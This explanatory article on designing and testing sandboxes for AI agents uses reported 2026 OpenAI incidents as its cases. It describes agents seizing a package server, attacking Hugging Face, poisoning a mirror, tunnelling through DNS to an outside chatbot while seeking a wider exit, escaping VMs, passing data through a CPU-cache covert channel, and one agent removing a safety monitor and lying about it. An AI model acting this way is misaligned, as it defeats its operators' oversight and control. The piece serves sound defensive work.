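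The evidence for what happened at Hugging Face is stronger than the evidence for what happened at OpenAI, because Hugging Face kept its own records. The stolen credentials matched, and Hugging Face's investigation found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. For the events at OpenAI, the reviewers saw the transcript of the agent believed to have first gained administrator access on June 26. The software developer Willison (2026) also points out that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with eight vulnerabilities, so outsiders can check that Artifactory had serious flaws. But OpenAI's own account is the main source for the responses to the June 27 and July 5 alerts and for the extent of the compromise on July 19.

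## How should a sandbox be built and tested for an attacker who starts inside?

Agents took over OpenAI's package server in June 2026. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July without the flaws it knew about, but agents got out through a different flaw within two days. An attacker who starts inside can move straight to the next weakness, so a sandbox has to limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

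Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a container, inside a VM on the company's own server. The agent uses three things from outside the VM:

- a package mirror, which is a local copy of public software packages
- the project folder, which the server shares with the VM
- an API key for the company's issue tracker, where customers report bugs

In the first version of this sandbox, the key is stored in the container, a firewall inside the VM limits outgoing connections, and the developers' laptops install software from the same mirror as the agent.

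### Design rules

The firewall should move from the VM to the server, where an agent with root in the VM can't change its rules. Monitoring should also run outside the VM for the same reason. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, a digest of other outlets' reports, mentions an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and then lied about it.

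The company should keep the API key out of the container and have a proxy on the server add it to the agent's requests. The agent can still use the key through the proxy while the job runs, so the key should work for only one project and expire when the job ends.

The issue tracker needs limits too. The agent has to read bug reports and post comments, but the same address probably also accepts file uploads and lets users create public projects. As the Cowork leak showed, approving an address allows every operation available there, so the company's proxy should pass only the two the agent needs. The agent could still leak data through comments if customers can read them.

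Much of the sandbox's security now depends on the proxy, which the company probably wrote itself. Anthropic found that the hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor in its products were dependable, but the proxy it had built itself failed. A small company should probably spend its review time on its proxy and leave the hypervisor to specialists.

The package mirror is part of the boundary because the agent can send it requests and other machines trust what it returns. OpenAI describes two attacks from July that used the mirror. In one, an agent got the mirror to store the agent's own container image under a trusted image's name. Any job that later requested the trusted image could have run the agent's code, though OpenAI found no evidence that one did. In the other, agents had the mirror fetch a malicious package and used a flaw in how it read packages to run code on the mirror.

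In the example, the same kinds of flaw could let the agent put hostile software on every developer's laptop. The company should give agents their own mirror, with a fixed set of packages, no uploads and no connection to the internet. A separate process that the agent can't control would add new packages.

Finally, the company should patch local flaws as urgently as remote ones, because the agent already has the local access they require. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, describes a test at the security company Trail of Bits. Dinaburg asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from a QEMU virtual machine on a Linux computer, and it did so three times:

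1. It used recently disclosed bugs in the host's kernel.
2. After Dinaburg fully updated the computer, it used bugs that were already public. Some had not yet reached the people who maintain the software packages, and others had not been classed as security bugs.
3. After Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU from the latest source code, it found several previously unknown flaws.

Fast patching would have stopped only the first escape, so the company also needs to expose less code to the agent. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker, which has few virtual devices, provided some containment in these tests, though vulnerabilities remained. Dinaburg ran the tests alone on one computer and restarted it whenever the model's attempts froze it. An operator who treats a frozen host as a sign of attack would give the model fewer attempts.

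### Testing one boundary at a time

A conventional security test starts outside and may end at the first barrier that holds, which leaves the barriers behind it untested. For an agent sandbox, the company can let the tester start past each barrier in turn and see what still stops them. The tester should work on a copy of the system and have its full documentation, since a capable agent may work out the design.

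Suppose the company has followed the rules above and the tester has root in the container. The tester finds no key, and the server's firewall blocks all traffic except to the mirror and the proxy. But the tester can edit a settings file in the project folder, and a developer's code editor would run the file's commands outside the sandbox. The company then makes such files read-only in the container's configuration.

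The company now gives the tester root on the VM without waiting for a break out of the container. The new protection on the settings files fails immediately, because the container software applied it inside the VM and root there can remove it. The server has to share those files as read-only instead. Anthropic offers this for Claude Cowork, where a shared folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Anthropic also warns that the host must resolve any links in a file path before checking it, because a link inside the shared folder can point to a file outside it.

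The tester also attacks the hypervisor at this stage, and this attack is likely to take the most time. A few failed attempts are only weak evidence that the hypervisor is secure, because by the earlier calculation for clean records, even 30 independent failures rule out only success rates above about 10%.

**The internal network.** The company then assumes that the hypervisor has failed and gives the tester control of the server, with all its network connections. The firewall and the proxy run on that server, so the tester can switch off the firewall and read the API key, though the key's narrow permissions limit the damage. The tester also finds that the mirror's administration page accepts a default password and that nothing else blocks the server's access to the internet. The company changes the password, puts a second firewall on separate equipment and moves the proxy to another machine.

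OpenAI ran tests of this kind in autumn 2026, using teams of AI agents as testers. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, some tests assumed that an agent had already left its sandbox, got past the monitors and taken full control of its host. The agent then had to try to reach the live internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* adds that the agents attacked isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure and received its code and configuration details.

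### Why the layers' failure chances don't simply multiply

Suppose the tests suggest that the container fails against a hostile agent 5% of the time, the VM 2% and the outer firewall 1%. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 0.001%

Now suppose there is also a chance s that one shared flaw defeats all three layers. Then

P(all three fail) = s + (1 − s) × 0.00001

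If s is 1%, the result is about 1.001%, roughly 1,000 times the first estimate. The table shows the effect of adding a fourth layer that fails 10% of the time.

| Chance of a shared flaw | Three layers | Fourth layer has the same flaw | Fourth layer is unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1% | 0.101% | 0.1001% | 0.0101% |
| 1% | 1.001% | 1.0001% | 0.1001% |

When a shared flaw is likely, adding a mediocre layer that works differently cuts the risk to a tenth, whereas another layer with the same flaw barely reduces it.

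OpenAI's tests found a real candidate for a shared flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the flaw could let attackers run their own code on affected systems, including ones that use Node.js or Bun, which run JavaScript programs, or Envoy, a network proxy. If the company's agent tools ran on Node.js and its outer proxy was Envoy, one flaw might defeat both. Patching promptly wouldn't have helped for most of the year, because Brotli's developers fixed the cause in the source code in February without knowing it was a security problem, and didn't release a new version at the time.

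Layers can also share an administrator password, or one person can make the same mistake in each. OpenAI notes that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

Testing one boundary at a time doesn't measure s, because the tester starts at each new position without having to break through the previous boundary. To look for shared flaws, the tester should also try whatever broke one layer on the next. The company can list the software, credentials and administrators that each layer depends on, and look for any that appear under more than one layer.

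### What stronger isolation costs

The biggest drawback of restricting a sandbox is usually that the agent becomes less useful. An agent with a fixed set of packages has to stop when it needs one outside that set, and an agent without a live network connection can't read current documentation.

VMs also start more slowly than simpler sandboxes and can fail while starting. In the first version of Cowork, any failure during startup made the whole product unusable, which is why Anthropic moved the agent loop out of the VM. Firecracker VMs can start quickly, but Cowork has to boot a full VM on an ordinary user's computer. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters in an hour-long job, but it would matter if the operator started a new VM for every command.

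A VM also hides the agent from the host's security software, as happened with Cowork. Anthropic notes that this is a problem for companies whose compliance rules require such visibility. The host can still monitor the VM's network connections and its changes to shared files as they happen.

OpenAI's overhead is much larger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. In August, OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." Cutting its data centres off completely from outside networks would add even more overhead, which former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler expects to be heavy, according to The Vanguard USA.

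Isolation can also save users effort. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, requests for the user's permission fell by 84%, because the agent could do more without asking. Users had been approving nearly all of those requests. Anthropic recommends stronger isolation when the user is less able to supervise the agent. An office worker using Cowork probably won't spot a dangerous command that a developer might, so Cowork has a stronger boundary than Claude Code.

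### OpenAI's hardening plan

On July 20, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI required every job in the affected research environment to run in a microVM and at first blocked all outgoing connections. Responders also removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

The longer-term plan, published in August, assumes that any job, service or machine may fall to an attacker, including through an unknown flaw. It has much in common with the rules above:

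- High-risk code runs in VM-based sandboxes, with one layer of network controls at the sandbox and a separate one around the cluster of machines.
- Technical controls stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.
- OpenAI isolates, restricts or replaces the shared services that jobs can reach.
- Decoys and automated tests check whether the controls still work.
- New tools let responders stop a whole class of tests at once.

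OpenAI also set time limits for its staff. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a serious violation and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. These limits address OpenAI's main failure before the attack on Hugging Face, which was that staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue.

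Many jobs stayed paused in August because their environments didn't yet meet the new standard, so the plan was still incomplete when another agent got around the network controls in September.

### The agent that got past DNS filtering

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes a September 20 training run in which an agent had to identify the author of a blog post from biographical clues. The agent was supposed to search an offline copy of the web, but the search tool returned unrelated results.

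The agent tried other search engines but couldn't reach them. It guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public benchmark for finding obscure information, and looked for the answer in a copy of the benchmark stored in the offline cache. It then tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy blocked the request.

The agent then found that the training environment's Domain Name System (DNS) server, which turns site names into numerical addresses, could pass queries to the public internet. It used this gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France worked, the agent sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for ways to search the web, fetch pages or set up a wider connection.

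The web proxy had worked as intended, but OpenAI had left open another shared service that could also carry messages, even though its August plan had identified such indirect routes as the problem. The direct harm was small compared with that in July, but the last four questions show that the agent was looking for a better way out.

Diario TI reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour in less than 15 minutes and a person began to review it soon afterwards. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had set for ruling out a false alarm.

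OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and limited DNS queries to approved domains and record types. It also decided not to resume training that model, even though the training already penalised this behaviour correctly. The model broke the rule anyway, which is a reason not to rely on training alone.

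### After the pause

OpenAI resumed frontier training on October 1, after its own agents had attacked the strengthened environment. It described the new arrangement on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that models in training keep their browsers, coding tools and applications but use them on stored web pages. The models may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI hasn't said what improvements would justify reconnecting them to the internet.

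The attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). This doesn't rule out routes that were hard to exploit or that the monitors would have detected. The agents did find previously unknown flaws and ways to escape VMs.

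The training environment isn't completely offline either, because OpenAI kept some outside connections for measurements, logs and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that its agents gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every one of these services. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened the network rules. The result supports its September advice to other developers to attack every service a model could reach during training, including the stored copy of the web, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

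Two agents in separate microVMs on the same host also exchanged test secrets without a network, using the processor's cache as a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. One agent removed chosen data from the cache, and the other measured how long that data took to reload. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI had asked the agents to communicate, and that in most tests of this kind it pointed them to the channel or gave them a protocol. It also notes that most of the channels are slow. OpenAI added checks for this behaviour to its monitors. Running jobs on separate machines would close the cache channel but leave expensive hardware idle.

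Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in the monitors too. METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes.

At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's stated policy was still to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) that the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. It now attacks its own containment continuously and monitors every internal use of frontier models that involves tools. In October, Anthropic also began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet, according to The Vanguard USA.

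Operators can copy only part of this arrangement. A model in training can learn from stored web pages, but a customer's agent may need live access to install a new package or answer an incoming email. Once a model has this wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on controls such as monitoring, so the design of the customer's own sandbox still matters after training.
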